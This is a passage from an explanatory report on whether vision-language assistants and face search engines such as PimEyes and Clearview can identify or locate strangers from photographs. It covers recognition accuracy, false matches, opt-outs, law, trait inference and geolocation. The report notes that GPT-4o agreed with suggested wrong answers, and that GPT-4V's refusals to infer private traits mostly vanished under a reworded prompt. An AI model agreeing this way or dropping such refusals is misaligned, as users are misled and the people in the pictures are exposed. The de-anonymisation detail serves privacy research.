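Training on image comparison helped more when Shahgir and colleagues taught Qwen3-VL 2B to match random squiggles across 1,000 pairs of images. The training included no faces, but the model's accuracy rose from 41.1% to 60.4% on unknown faces and from 77.1% to 89.8% on known ones. Gemma 3 4B improved less, from 32.4% to 38.8% on unknown faces. Training can therefore correct at least some of the poor matching, but 60.4% with four options is still far from reliable.

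Training on identities is the more direct remedy. Sony and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning a general foundation model, the class that includes CLIP, gave better face recognition than training a new model from scratch when data were limited. This shows that general models are a good starting point, but not that they match the best dedicated systems. The general models that researchers have tested still have the weakness, but training on identities is a plausible way for a developer to reduce it.

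Fine-tuning could also add particular people to a model's weights. Shahgir and colleagues taught Qwen3-VL 2B arbitrary names for ten squiggles. Its accuracy at matching the squiggles rose from 29% to 86% when the names were ordinary words such as "brick" and "anchor", and to 70% when they were human names such as "John" and "Mary". Shahgir and colleagues did not try this with faces, but Hintersdorf and colleagues had shown that CLIP can learn people added to its training data. Somebody with labelled pictures of a school's staff might teach an open model their names, which would make premise 2 false for the teacher in that copy of the model. Storing the portraits in a gallery would be simpler and probably more accurate.

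### Commercial assistants

There seem to be no public verification results for the strongest commercial models of 2026. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel say the licences of the photograph collections prevented them from using commercial models, and the infrared study excluded such models to avoid sending biometric data to another company.

The closest result comes from *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026), in which a version of Google's Gemini judged 90.0% of face pairs correctly. It scored 94.5% for Black women and white men but only 80.1% for Asian women. The open model Gemma averaged 75.8%. The gap suggests that commercial assistants may be more accurate than results for open models indicate, but an error rate of one in ten is still far too high for checking a long list of candidates. *Balancing Foundation Models and Trait-Specific Learning for Forehead-Crease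 Recognition* (2026) found that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini all did worse than specialised systems at a related task, matching people by their forehead creases.

Sony and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each of 200 pairs of photographs from LFW showed the same person, and it was right every time. They had deliberately included 100 pairs that AdaFace had judged wrongly. AdaFace rarely makes such mistakes, so the result does not show that GPT-4o is better in general. The people in LFW were also in the news, so GPT-4o may have recognised some of them.

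GPT-4o's answers changed when the question suggested an answer. The researchers asked about the same pairs again, this time giving GPT-4o AdaFace's result and asking for an explanation. Of 50 pairs in which AdaFace had wrongly matched two different people, GPT-4o now judged only 6 correctly. A user who uploads the bus stop snapshot with Anna Berg's portrait and asks why they show the same woman makes a similar suggestion. If they are different women, the assistant may still list matching features.

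## How face search engines find a person from one photograph

A face search engine compares a snapshot with every face in its index and returns the pages where the closest ones appear. The user doesn't have to guess who the stranger might be, as they would if they were comparing the snapshot with a labelled portrait. Dedicated recognisers already do this kind of comparison well. Because the engine makes billions of comparisons, it can find people nobody had thought of, but each comparison could also produce a false match.

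### From a web page to a search result

Suppose a crawler, a program that downloads web pages and follows their links, reaches the staff page of Anna Berg's school. The engine prepares her portrait for searching in four steps:

1. A detector finds each face on the page and draws a box around it.
2. A second program locates the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth, then rotates and resizes the face so that they sit in standard positions. Engineers call this alignment.
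3. A recognition network turns the aligned face into an embedding.
4. The engine stores the embedding together with the address of the page.

When someone uploads a snapshot of Berg at a bus stop, the engine detects and aligns her face, computes its embedding and looks for the nearest embeddings in the index. It discards those below a similarity threshold and sorts the rest. The user sees the matching pictures with links to the pages they came from.

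An embedding of 512 numbers, at four bytes each, takes up about two kilobytes, so the embeddings of ten billion faces would take up about 20 terabytes and fit on one or two large hard drives.

Searching them quickly is harder. ROC, an American face recognition company, says its software searches 12 million records in 1.45 seconds. At that speed, a search through ten billion faces would take about 20 minutes, but PimEyes advertises results in under five seconds. An engine can divide the work among many machines, or it can group similar embeddings in advance and search only the groups most similar to the new face. With ten billion embeddings in 100,000 equal groups, an engine could compare the new face with the average of each group and then search the 20 closest groups in full. That takes about 2.1 million comparisons instead of ten billion. The shortcut occasionally misses a person whose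 picture is in a group the engine did not search.

### Why one picture can be enough

The engine can recognise Berg without any training on her, because its network has learnt from pictures of other people how to compare faces. ArcFace, which Jiankang Deng and colleagues published in 2019, is a widely used method for training such networks.

The training pictures carry labels such as "person 5,213", which show which pictures belong together. The method assigns each person a direction in the space of embeddings, and the network learns to place every picture close to its own person's direction. Like CLIP's training, ArcFace uses a softmax, but it adds a penalty, the margin m, to the angle between a picture and the right direction:

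share of the right person = exp(s × cos(θ + m)) / [exp(s × cos(θ + m)) + sum of exp(s × cos θⱼ) over everyone else]

Here θ is the angle between the picture and the direction of the person it shows, and θⱼ is the angle between the picture and the direction of another person, j. The scale factor s is usually 64, and m is usually 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees.

Suppose a picture is 40 degrees from the direction for the person it shows and 60 degrees from the direction for the only other person. The cosines are 0.77 and 0.50, so without the margin the right person's share would be almost 100%, and the network would learn almost nothing more from this picture. With the margin, the method treats the 40 degrees as about 69, which lowers the cosine to 0.36 and the right person's share to about 0.02%. Training therefore keeps pulling the picture closer to the right direction until the angle is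 well below 31 degrees. Over many pictures, this produces a tight cluster for each person and wide gaps between the clusters.

After training, the developers keep the network and discard the directions, which correspond only to people in the training collection. To separate tens of thousands of people, the network has to learn features that stay the same across pictures of one person but differ between people. Those features also distinguish people outside that collection, which is how AdaFace, a later recogniser of the same type, matched strangers so accurately in the tests by Sony and colleagues.

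Adding Berg to the index therefore takes only one embedding. More pictures of her still help, because one may be closer to the snapshot in age or angle.

Face recognition has become much better at matching photos of a person at different ages. In slides on the state of the technology, Patrick Grother of NIST compares two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart.

| Algorithm | Similarity score | Share of different-person pairs scoring as high | Outcome |
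|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia, 2024 | 6803.72 | Less than 1 in 2 million | Strong match |
| Paravision, 2025 | 0.4118 | Less than 1 in 2 million | Strong match |
| NEC, 2014 | 0.562 | 0.2% | Failed |
| Cogent, 2014 | 2521 | 48% | Failed |

This is only one pair of pictures of one man, but it also shows that a raw score means little by itself. NEC's failed match scored higher than Paravision's strong one because each algorithm uses its own scale. To interpret a score, we need to know how often pictures of two different people would reach it.

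### Searching for a picture instead of a face

Reverse image search also takes a photograph and returns web pages, but it compares whole pictures. TinEye and Google Lens mainly look for identical or visually similar images, not for a person's face, according to *PimEyes gratuit*, a French guide to such tools from museeinformatique.fr.

If a fraudster crops Berg's staff portrait and uses it on a dating profile, a reverse image search may find the copy. It is much less useful for the bus stop snapshot, which is a new picture with different clothes, light and background, and the most similar images online may show other women at bus stops.

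This difference affects how we interpret the results from Shahariar and colleagues. They chose their low-visibility people partly because Google Lens found few or no matches for the pictures, but a face search engine might have found other photographs of some of these people.

### False matches in an index of 900 million faces

*Face Recognition for the Masses*, an article on an early version of PimEyes, reported that the company had extracted data from over 900 million faces. We can estimate how many wrong candidates a search of such an index would return by multiplying the number of faces by the false match rate, which is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts as matches. The rates below are illustrative.

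| Faces in the index | Wrong candidates at a rate of one in a million | Wrong candidates at a rate of one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 900 million | 900 | 0.9 |
| 10 billion | 10,000 | 10 |
| 70 billion | 70,000 | 70 |

The larger sizes roughly match what PimEyes and Clearview AI now claim, although the companies count images, and an image can contain several faces. At the AdaFace test's rate of one in 10,000, a search of even the smallest index would return about 90,000 wrong candidates.

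With an average of 0.9 wrong candidates per search, about 59% of searches would return at least one wrong face if the errors were spread at random. When the person searched for has no photograph online, any candidates returned are wrong.

In practice, errors are more common for some people than for others, because some have many lookalikes of the same age, sex and origin and some have hardly any. An index also contains pictures rather than people, so one lookalike with 50 photographs online may appear 50 times, which a user could easily mistake for 50 confirmations.

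A higher threshold removes wrong candidates but also causes more misses. Sorting by similarity helps if the person is in the index, because a good picture of them will usually rank above the lookalikes. If the person isn't in the index, a lookalike ranks first.

Some engines label their scores in words. FaceCheck.ID's *Reverse Image Search*, the home page of another public face search engine, describes scores of 90 to 100 as a "Certain Match", 83 to 89 as confident, 70 to 82 as uncertain and 50 to 69 as weak. It also warns that many unrelated people look alike and that users should never rely on a face search alone. This warning is a better guide than the labels because, if an index grows tenfold and the scores keep the same meaning, about ten times as many strangers will reach any given score, including one labelled "certain".

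### What NIST's tests show

NIST regularly tests how well companies' algorithms find a person in a gallery of millions. NIST (2021) defines the false negative identification rate as the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to find them, and the false positive identification rate as the share of searches for people outside the gallery that wrongly return a match.

The galleries consist mainly of official portraits. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) describes a main collection of 26.6 million fairly well-controlled photographs of 12.3 million people, and three smaller sets of less controlled pictures.

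The best algorithms rarely miss anyone in such galleries. According to ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024), NEC achieved a false negative rate of 0.15%. The newest results are from August 2026. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) says it came first in most of the tests, including a search of mugshots of 12 million people, and cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. This is the company's own account, and its ranking does not show how many errors remain.

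An older result for IDEMIA is more useful for estimating error rates in a larger index. ID Tech Wire reported that the company's algorithm missed 0.16% of people in a gallery of 1.6 million mugshots and 0.35% in a gallery of visa and border photographs. NIST had set the threshold so that 0.3% of searches for people outside the gallery produced a false alarm. At 1.6 million comparisons per search, that is about one false match in 530 million comparisons.

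If the same rate held on the web, a search through 900 million faces would return about 1.7 wrong candidates, and a search through ten billion about 19. One in a billion is therefore a much more realistic rate than one in a million for a good algorithm with good pictures.

In a 2020 edition of its report, NIST attributed the low error rates to mostly excellent mugshots, taken of cooperative people with an attendant present. Web pictures are often worse, because people at a wedding or a demonstration look away, stand in shadow or fill only a small corner of the frame.

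In 2021, NIST also removed pictures from its own test that showed profile views, tattoos containing faces, faces on T-shirts or photographs on the wall behind the person. This lowered every algorithm's false negative rate. A web crawler constantly comes across posters, T-shirts and framed photographs, and nobody can check billions of pictures by hand.

The tests measure only whether an algorithm finds a person who is known to be in a gallery, but a user also depends on the engine having indexed a photo of that person. A face search engine with an excellent algorithm will still fail if its crawler never reached the school's staff page.

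### PimEyes

PimEyes says that it searches more than ten billion images, updates its index more than 50 million times a day and has over 500,000 users. On its home page, it advertises accuracies of both 99.5% and 98% without explaining what either number measures. Neither can be the share of comparisons that the engine gets right, because even at 99.5%, a search that made ten billion comparisons would produce 50 million errors.

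Anyone can use the site by uploading up to five photographs and agreeing to the terms. In October 2026, a German subscriber paid €32.90 a month for up to 75 searches a day, according to *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* ("A ban that nobody enforces"), an article on the news site netzpolitik.org. Higher plans allow 125 searches a day or an unlimited number. Subscribers can also set up alerts for new pictures of a face, with up to 500 alerts on the highest plan.

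In 2022, Biometric Update's *PimEyes owner insists on ‘ethical use’ of facial recognition search site* listed blogs, news articles, wedding galleries, review sites and pornographic sites among PimEyes's sources, but not social media. However, *Face Recognition for the Masses* reported that the engine had returned pictures from Instagram, Twitter and YouTube, although the company said it did not crawl social media. PimEyes may have found some of those pictures on other sites that had republished them.

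PimEyes tells customers to search only for themselves. It has blocked searches for children's faces since 2023 (Malwarebytes, *Face search engine PimEyes stops searches of children's faces*, 2023), but adults have little protection against searches by others. US senator Marsha Blackburn (2025) complained in a letter to the company that activists had used its engine to identify at least 20 immigration officers. The activists' organiser, Dominick Skinner, claimed that 35% of a face was enough to identify someone. In a second letter, Blackburn asked how PimEyes checks that customers follow its "self-search only" rule.

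PimEyes could enforce that rule with its own technology. John Gunn, head of the identification company Token, told Biometric Update that it could ask customers for a photo ID and limit the search to the face on it. Matching the search photo to the ID would be verification, a much easier task than the search itself.

Independent tests of PimEyes are small. When journalists at The New York Times tried it on colleagues in 2022, it found pictures of all of them, including some pictures they had never seen. It succeeded even when they wore a mask or sunglasses or had their face turned away in the uploaded photograph. These results are impressive, but journalists tend to have more pictures online than most people.

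In April 2023, staff at the prosecutor's office in Cook County, Illinois, searched PimEyes for three local public figures and one private citizen, all Illinois residents. They found pictures of all four, according to the Cook County State's Attorney's *Data Privacy Alert* (2024). PimEyes claimed at the time to have blocked all data that it could reasonably link to Illinois residents. The test shows that the block didn't work reliably and that the engine can find a private individual, but a single case can't show how often it does.

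The most useful test would be to upload a new snapshot of each of several hundred people who have one known picture online, and count how often the search engine returns the page with that picture, someone else's face, or nothing. Nobody seems to have published such a test of PimEyes or Clearview AI.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI has a larger index but restricts who may search it. The company describes itself in its principles as a search engine for more than 70 billion publicly available images, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (September 2026). In 2023 it claimed 30 billion.

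Clearview AI said in a 2023 press release that its sources include news sites, mugshot sites and public social media. Social media coverage matters a great deal for finding private individuals, many of whom have never been in the news but have a public profile with their name and photograph. Clearview's index probably includes more of these people than PimEyes's does, although no independent comparison of the two exists.

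Members of the public cannot buy access to Clearview AI. A lawyer for the company told a British court in October 2026 that 190 of its 236 clients were police, federal investigative or military bodies, and that the rest also worked in law enforcement or national security. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* reported these figures. One client, US Customs and Border Protection, sought 15 licences in February 2026 for Border Patrol intelligence staff.

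An investigator uploads a picture to Clearview and gets matching images with links. The investigator can also save the search and get a notification when Clearview finds another match. Clearview requires a human to review a possible match before treating it as an identification, and says it records the picture, purpose and user for each search.

These rules make Clearview easier to audit than PimEyes, which relies on users ticking a box. They do not affect who is in Clearview's index, which includes people with no connection to any investigation.

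### Where the name comes from

A match only connects two faces, and the user has to find the name on the linked page, in a caption, a profile or the site's URL. Clearview said in 2022 that its platform supplied no names, addresses or dates of birth and that investigators had to follow the links themselves.

A page often reveals more than a name. Malwarebytes points out that a blog post or a photograph on a workplace website may tell a stalker where someone works or roughly where they live. The staff page gives Berg's name, job and workplace.

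The page can also be wrong. FaceCheck.ID warns that online scammers use photographs of innocent people. If a scammer has put Berg's portrait on a dating profile under the name "Sofia Lind", and the engine has indexed that profile but not the staff page, the search will match Berg's face correctly but lead to the wrong name. Even a perfect face recognition algorithm couldn't prevent this, so the user has to check both that the faces match and that the page is reliable.

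When a page gives no name, a user may still find one by combining several results, though this takes work and can fail. An uncaptioned picture of a woman at a choir concert could lead to the choir's website, which lists its members, and a second picture could show her outside a particular school.

The companies choose to separate the match from the name, though the technology doesn't require it. A Clearview patent granted in 2022 describes a crawler that collects personal information along with faces, so that a match could bring up a stored name, address and telephone number. Clearview's InquiryIQ prototype would gather such details after a search. Blackburn is right that the separation makes little practical difference if one click leads from the face to the name, though PimEyes relies on it to defend itself.

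### People the engines miss

A search fails if the engine has no usable picture of the person, most obviously when there is no photograph of them online. This may be rarer than it seems, because others can publish pictures of someone without their knowledge. TRT World gives the example of a passer-by filmed by a security camera during a street fight, whose picture a news site then publishes. A face search could find that picture, but the page would probably not name the passer-by.

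Many people have pictures only in places that the crawler cannot or does not visit. According to the French guide, a search does not open password-protected pages or private social media accounts, so somebody with thousands of pictures on a private account may be missing from the index. If a school put its staff page behind a login, future crawls would not reach the teacher's photograph there, but an engine might still keep an embedding it already holds.

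The engine may also have a picture but fail to match it. The face in the indexed picture might be too small, the picture might be too old, or the uploaded snapshot might be blurred. Finally, the company may hide a result, as PimEyes says it does for people who opt out.

### Opting out of PimEyes

To opt out of PimEyes, a person submits a photograph of their face and a copy of an identity document. The Cook County prosecutors found that the request form told people to leave their name visible on the document, while the privacy policy told them to cover everything except the photograph. The prosecutors advised covering the name and said they had not determined whether the contradiction was an oversight or a deceptive practice.

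This means that a person must prove who they are to leave the index, while a stranger can search for them without proving anything.

The opt-out is also unreliable. Cher Scarlett, a computer engineer, discovered through PimEyes that pictures of her sexual exploitation years earlier were online. She first paid $299.99 a month for a plan that included help getting pictures taken down, and PimEyes later refunded her. The pictures kept appearing, so she used the free opt-out. In April 2022, PimEyes told her it had removed the potential results containing her face. Weeks later, The New York Times searched for her face and still found about 100 results, including some of the pictures she had tried to hide.

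Giorgi Gobronidze, the owner of PimEyes, explained that opting out hides indexed photographs that are very similar to the one the person submitted, but does not prevent anyone from searching for a face. The opt-out therefore depends on a similarity threshold. Submitting a recent selfie may hide other recent portraits but not a picture taken 15 years ago or from the side. PimEyes could hide more of these pictures by lowering the threshold, but it would then also hide pictures of other people who look similar.

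For this reason, the company recommends making several requests with different photographs. TRT World reports that the opt-out covers only images already in the index, so a new picture, or a new copy of an old one, can appear later. A person who wants to stay hidden may have to repeat the process indefinitely. Even a successful opt-out leaves the picture on the original website and does not affect other search engines.

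Complaining to a regulator has not worked well either. Matthias Marx, a security expert in Hamburg, found his face in PimEyes in 2020 and asked the city's data protection authority to act. The authority closed the case after five years. According to *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt*, it considered the search engine unlawful but said the company, now apparently based in Dubai, did not answer its enquiries. Marx is suing to reverse the decision. He argues that the authority could freeze payments, because PimEyes uses a payment company with a branch in the Netherlands.

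### The law on face databases

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or surveillance footage. The ban has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover, but Germany only appointed an authority to enforce it in the summer of 2026, and PimEyes was still available there in October. Courts elsewhere have mostly considered whether local privacy law covers Clearview, an American company. Biometric Update's *Appeals Court confirms Clearview AI biometric data collection violates BC privacy law* reports that in February 2026 a Canadian appeal court upheld an order to stop collecting images of people in British Columbia and delete those it had. Clearview argued that it could not exclude one province, but the court noted that it had already done something similar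 for Illinois. In the UK, the data protection regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete UK residents' data. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that UK law did not apply, a higher tribunal reversed that ruling in 2025, and the Court of Appeal scheduled a hearing for 19 to 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, reports that the campaign group Privacy International disputes that serving foreign police exempts a company from UK law. In the United States, a federal appeals court in July 2026 threw out a class settlement that would have given the people in Clearview's database a stake in the company. Biometric Update's *Court rejects deal, reopens Clearview AI lawsuit over biometric data collection* explains that the judges objected to how the lawyers had represented people from different states, not to the stake itself,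 so the ruling does not decide whether Clearview may keep collecting faces.

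## What a photograph reveals apart from the face

Premise 3, that nothing else in the picture supplies the name, is false if the picture shows a name badge that an assistant can read. Without search tools, an assistant can still read text in a photograph, guess the person's age, job or income, and estimate where the photographer was standing. Of these clues, only the text can name a private individual directly, but the others reduce the number of people it could be.

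### Names written in the picture

Many everyday pictures contain names. Conference guests wear badges, and a screenshot of a video call usually shows a name under each face. A model can name even an obscure person in these pictures, because it only has to read the text. A rule against recognising faces may not prevent this, and a developer may not want it to, since a blind user could reasonably ask an assistant to read out a badge.

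Text too small to read in a photograph can still reveal private information. Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, give an example in which GPT-4V is asked where the owner of a kitchen lives, using a picture that includes a document too small to read. The model indicates which part of the picture to enlarge, and then recognises the document as a Colorado state tax filing, which would also have a name on it.

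A legible name may belong to somebody else, though. A fan's football shirt usually carries a player's name, and a van may carry the surname of the company's founder. Many badges give only a first name. With a captioned group photograph, the model also has to match each name to the right person. One of the models in Woolf's test named Zuckerberg and Chan in the wrong order.

Other text can single somebody out without naming them. *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Aufschläger, Folz and colleagues, 2026) classes licence plates as direct identifiers, unlike clothing and other objects that may identify a person only in context. A plate number belongs to a single car, but a model can't get the owner's name from it without access to a register.

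### From a town of 50,000 to five people

Suppose a photograph shows the person who has no photographs online. She is standing outside a warehouse in a work uniform, without a badge. The model works out the town and the company from the sign and the uniform, and estimates her sex and age from her appearance. The numbers below are invented.

| What the model has inferred | People who still fit | Yes-or-no questions needed to single her out |
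|---|---|---|
| The town | 50,000 | 15.6 |
| The workplace | 40 | 5.3 |
| Her sex | 20 | 4.3 |
| Her age, between 30 and 39 | 5 | 2.3 |

The last column is the base-2 logarithm of the number of people, because an ideal yes-or-no question halves the group. Knowing the workplace narrows the group as much as about ten such questions, while knowing sex and age together narrows it as much as three. A uniform and a sign can therefore reveal much more than the person's general appearance.

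The assistant can now describe the person in the picture as a woman in her thirties who works at this warehouse, which fits five people. Another clue, such as a forklift that only one of the five drives, might narrow the group to one, but the assistant still wouldn't have her name.

The name has to come from somewhere else. The user may have a staff list or know someone who works there, and an assistant with web search might find the name online. The model may also have learnt it from text. If a village has one priest, and the model's training data includes his name from the parish website, the model could name him from his robes and the sign outside the church, even if the data includes no picture of his face.

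Premises 1 and 2 do not rule this out, because they concern faces and names that occur together. Models did something similar when they named people in famous photographs after researchers had replaced the faces. Ordinary settings are much less informative, and Caldarella and colleagues found that changing the background hardly affected how often models named celebrities. To name the priest, a model would need to have memorised a fact that may appear on only one or two web pages, and the parish might have a new priest by now. The warehouse worker is safer, because she shares her job with many others. Even if the model had memorised the staff list, it could not identify which of the five women was in the picture.

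The chance of a mistake also grows with each detail used to narrow the group. If the model is right about the workplace 90% of the time, about sex 95% and about the age band 75%, and the errors are independent, all three are right only 64% of the time. In the other 36% of cases, the woman in the photograph is not among the five, and a user who investigates them will be investigating the wrong people.

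More photographs of the same person would provide more clues. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) describes a system that analyses details within and across a person's pictures to infer such things as health conditions and psychological traits. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) also cites studies in which combining images produced increasingly detailed profiles. The argument covers only a single photograph, so it does not apply when a user has saved someone's whole album.

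### How well models infer personal traits

Tömekçe and colleagues ran an early test of what models can infer from ordinary pictures. They collected images that people had posted on Reddit under pseudonyms, mostly of rooms and belongings rather than people. The researchers labeled each image with what they could infer about the poster, with web searches allowed, and discarded any label that the poster's last 100 comments contradicted. This left 554 labels in eight categories, and they then asked seven models to infer the same facts from the images alone.

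GPT-4V was the most accurate, with 77.6% of the labels right. The best open model, CogAgent-VQA, reached 66.4%.

| Attribute | Labels | GPT-4V's accuracy | What counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 128 | 94.5% | Same category |
| Home location | 77 | 87.0% | At least the right country |
| Place of the picture | 92 | 79.3% | At least the right country |
| Education | 36 | 77.8% | Same category |
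| Occupation | 31 | 77.4% | Same or very similar job |
| Age | 82 | 74.4% | Age ranges overlap by more than half |
| Marital status | 26 | 69.2% | Partner or no partner |
| Income | 82 | 46.3% | Same category |

GPT-4V was still 76.4% accurate on labels from images that showed no part of a person. In one example, it inferred from a Wisconsin football team's logo on the wall of a student room that the occupant probably came from Wisconsin.

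These figures cover only details that the researchers could infer from the images themselves, so they do not show that a random photograph gives away three-quarters of its owner's personal details. The scoring was also generous. GPT-4V's accuracy on where people lived fell from 87.0% to 58.4% when it had to give the right city or state wherever the label was that specific. No label was a name, so the test provides no evidence that a model can work out a person's name from a set of traits.

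The biggest change was in time and cost. Labelling took the researchers about 40 hours, which they valued at $1,400, while GPT-4V processed the same images in five minutes for $12. If a program can study thousands of pictures in an afternoon, people who post a picture of their living room have much less reason than before to assume that it will go unexamined.

Refusals again depended on the wording. When the researchers asked directly, GPT-4V refused 54.5% of the questions and got 20.6% right. With a reworded prompt, it refused 1.2% and got 76.0% right.

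Those models are now old, but income is still hard to infer. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) tested six newer models on invented social media profiles, some with text alone and some with images too. All six scored below 6 out of 100 for income, while the best scores for details such as occupation and hobbies were much higher. Adding images raised the average score for age from 7.19 to 43.99. A model is therefore more likely to get the warehouse worker's age right than her salary.

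A more recent study by a different team covers many more kinds of personal detail but uses an easier task. Hrynenko, Baranouskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Which Private Attributes Do VLMs Agree On and Predict Well?*, gave three small open models 8,000 photographs and a list of 67 attributes, including age group, tattoo, signature and full name. The models only had to label each attribute as visible or not. A model could therefore correctly label age group as visible without estimating the person's age.

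The models rarely missed an attribute that a human annotator had marked as present, but they often reported attributes that the annotator had not marked. The researchers checked 50 pictures with these extra attributes for each of five attributes. The annotator had overlooked the attribute and the models were right in 64% of the cases for age group, but only 18% for gender. Many of the models' errors involved statues, drawings and dolls. The three models agreed most about age group, gender and hair colour, but the low figure for gender shows that they can agree and still be wrong.

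False alarms matter most for rare attributes, and a visible full name is probably one of them. Suppose 100 of the 8,000 photographs show a full name, and a model finds 90 of these but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Of the 485 pictures it flags, 395 would show no full name. Hrynenko and colleagues also cite an earlier evaluation in which models had difficulty recognising specific details such as home addresses and telephone numbers. A model may therefore detect personal text in a picture and still misread it.

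### How precisely a model can locate a photograph

Landmarks make a place easy to recognise, but pictures of private life rarely contain them. For *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) took 500 photographs around six Californian cities to imitate what people post online. Each showed a person in public, a home, or both, and the researchers posed for the pictures themselves. They asked 13 models for an address and gave the same task to 268 people without special training, who could search the web. They checked the answers against the coordinates recorded by the researchers' phones.

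| One guess per picture | Pictures with a usable answer | Median error | Within 564 metres, all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people, with web search | 99.1% | 37.2 km | 6.0% |
| OpenAI o3, without tools | 80.8% | 5.5 km | 14.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.4% | 4.4 km | 17.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.5% | 4.6 km | 19.7% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 0.4 km | 6.0% |

The limit of 564 metres comes from California's privacy law, which treats location data at least that precise as sensitive. On this measure, o3 did more than twice as well as the untrained people, even though only the people could search the web.

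The median errors are less reliable because they cover only the pictures for which a model gave a usable answer, and the researchers filtered out extreme errors. GPT-4o seems the most precise because it answered so few questions, presumably the easier ones. When the researchers told it to analyse the visual clues first, it answered 73.8% of the questions it had left unanswered, with a median error of 15.5 km.

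A circle with a radius of 564 metres covers about one square kilometre, which in a suburb with 3,000 residents per square kilometre contains about 3,000 people. At o3's median error of 5.5 km, the circle covers about 94 square kilometres and, at the same density, contains about 280,000 people. Location alone is therefore usually a weaker clue than the warehouse sign, unless the model finds the exact building.

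o3's best guesses placed 71 pictures in the right census tract, which is roughly a neighbourhood, and 34 in the right census block, which is roughly a street. Pictures of homes were harder to locate. Averaged across models, the share of guesses within 564 metres was about 11 percentage points lower for homes without people than for people in public places, and about three points lower still for people at home. Luo and colleagues did not photograph the inside of private homes, so their results don't show how well models can locate a selfie taken in a bedroom.

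### What web search adds

Luo and colleagues tested o3 with and without web search on a separate set of 50 Google Street View pictures from across the United States. Search raised the share of pictures that o3 placed within 564 metres of the correct location from 16% to 34%, and reduced the median error from 6.42 km to 1.09 km. The gain is large, though the higher share amounts to only nine more pictures.

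The researchers also had o3 retry 30 of the Californian pictures it had failed to locate, now with the ability to search the web and zoom in. Its median error fell from 64.2 km to 26.7 km. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of the tools, because the pictures were chosen for o3's poor results on them, and a second attempt without tools might also have gone better.

A single distinctive object can narrow a location from a city to an exact address. o3 identified a church in the Chinese city of Suzhou from a photograph that included its steel cross. When the researchers covered the cross, o3 could name only the city. But covering one clue often had little effect when the picture contained several others, so hiding a house number may not prevent a model from locating the house.

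### Results on models from 2026

More recent tests confirm that models are good at finding the right region, but street-level accuracy remains uncertain. In *GeoAgent* (2026), models could move through the streets around an unknown starting point before guessing where they were. Gemini 3.0 Flash had a median error of 5 km and named the right city 50.1% of the time, compared with 7.1% for the human reference group. Across models, accuracy ranged from 52.4% to 81.2% for countries but only from 14.3% to 50.1% for cities. A single snapshot gives a model less information than these tests did.

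Experts still seem to have a small lead over models. Georgia Tech (2026) reports that a team of top human geolocators achieved 96% accuracy on a set of images, while the best of four models, which included GPT-5 and a version of Gemini, reached 90%. These percentages depend on how close a guess must be to count as correct, as the gap between country and city accuracy in *GeoAgent* shows.

A convincing clue can also lead a model to the wrong town. The investigative group Bellingcat gave models a picture of a beach hotel in Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel behind it. According to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), most of the older models identified the country but not the town, and many chose Scheveningen, another seaside resort, because of the Ferris wheel. A user who relied on that answer to look for the hotel's staff would search in the wrong town. On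 five of the hardest pictures in the trial, the expensive GPT-5 Pro did no better than the older o4-mini-high.

None of these tests measured how well a 2026 model can locate an ordinary private home from one photograph. The Californian pictures are the closest evidence, but the models tested on them date from 2025 or earlier.

### Harm without a name

Premise 3 therefore holds for most snapshots without legible names, but that may not protect the person in the picture. A user who doesn't know the warehouse worker's name but knows where she works can wait outside at the end of her shift. If the picture shows her house and the model finds the address, the user can go there.

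Privacy researchers therefore treat location as a separate danger from identification. *Nowhere to Hide?*, a February 2026 report by the campaign group Privacy International, lists tracking, gendered threats and commercial misuse among the risks, as well as identification. In *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025), Grainge, Waheed and colleagues warn of stalking and surveillance and expect the models to become more precise.

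Developers could train models to give less precise locations when a picture seems private. The models would then have to distinguish requests that may be harmless, such as locating a holiday photograph, from those that may not be, such as locating a stranger's front garden. *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* (Yang, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 14 models make this distinction, using pictures for which people had judged how much it was appropriate to reveal. In sensitive situations, the models often revealed more than people considered appropriate.

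The argument's conclusion is only about whether an assistant can name a stranger. A violent former partner already knows the person's name and needs the address. He may have just one recent photograph, posted by a friend, and premise 3 doesn't rule out that the assistant could work out the address from it.

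## Assistants that can search the web or call a face search engine

Premise 4 is that the assistant has no tool for looking the person up. Taken literally, this is often false today, because ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can all search the web. But whether a tool helps to name a stranger depends on what it compares, and an ordinary web search matches words rather than faces.

### Three kinds of tool

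To search, a model writes a request, and a separate program runs the search and adds the results to the text the model is working from. The model can then write another request. Developers call a model that works in this loop an agent. *VisBrowse-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that answer questions about pictures, describes an agent with five tools: text search, image search, reverse image search, cropping, and opening a web page. None of them is a dedicated face search. The image search takes words and returns pictures, so only the reverse image search starts from the user's picture.

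Text search can turn clues into candidate names. If the assistant reads the name of a school on a sign behind the teacher, it can look for the school's website and staff list. Reverse image search finds copies of the picture and their captions, while face search finds other pictures of the same person.

| What the user has | Text search | Reverse image search | Face search |
|---|---|---|---|
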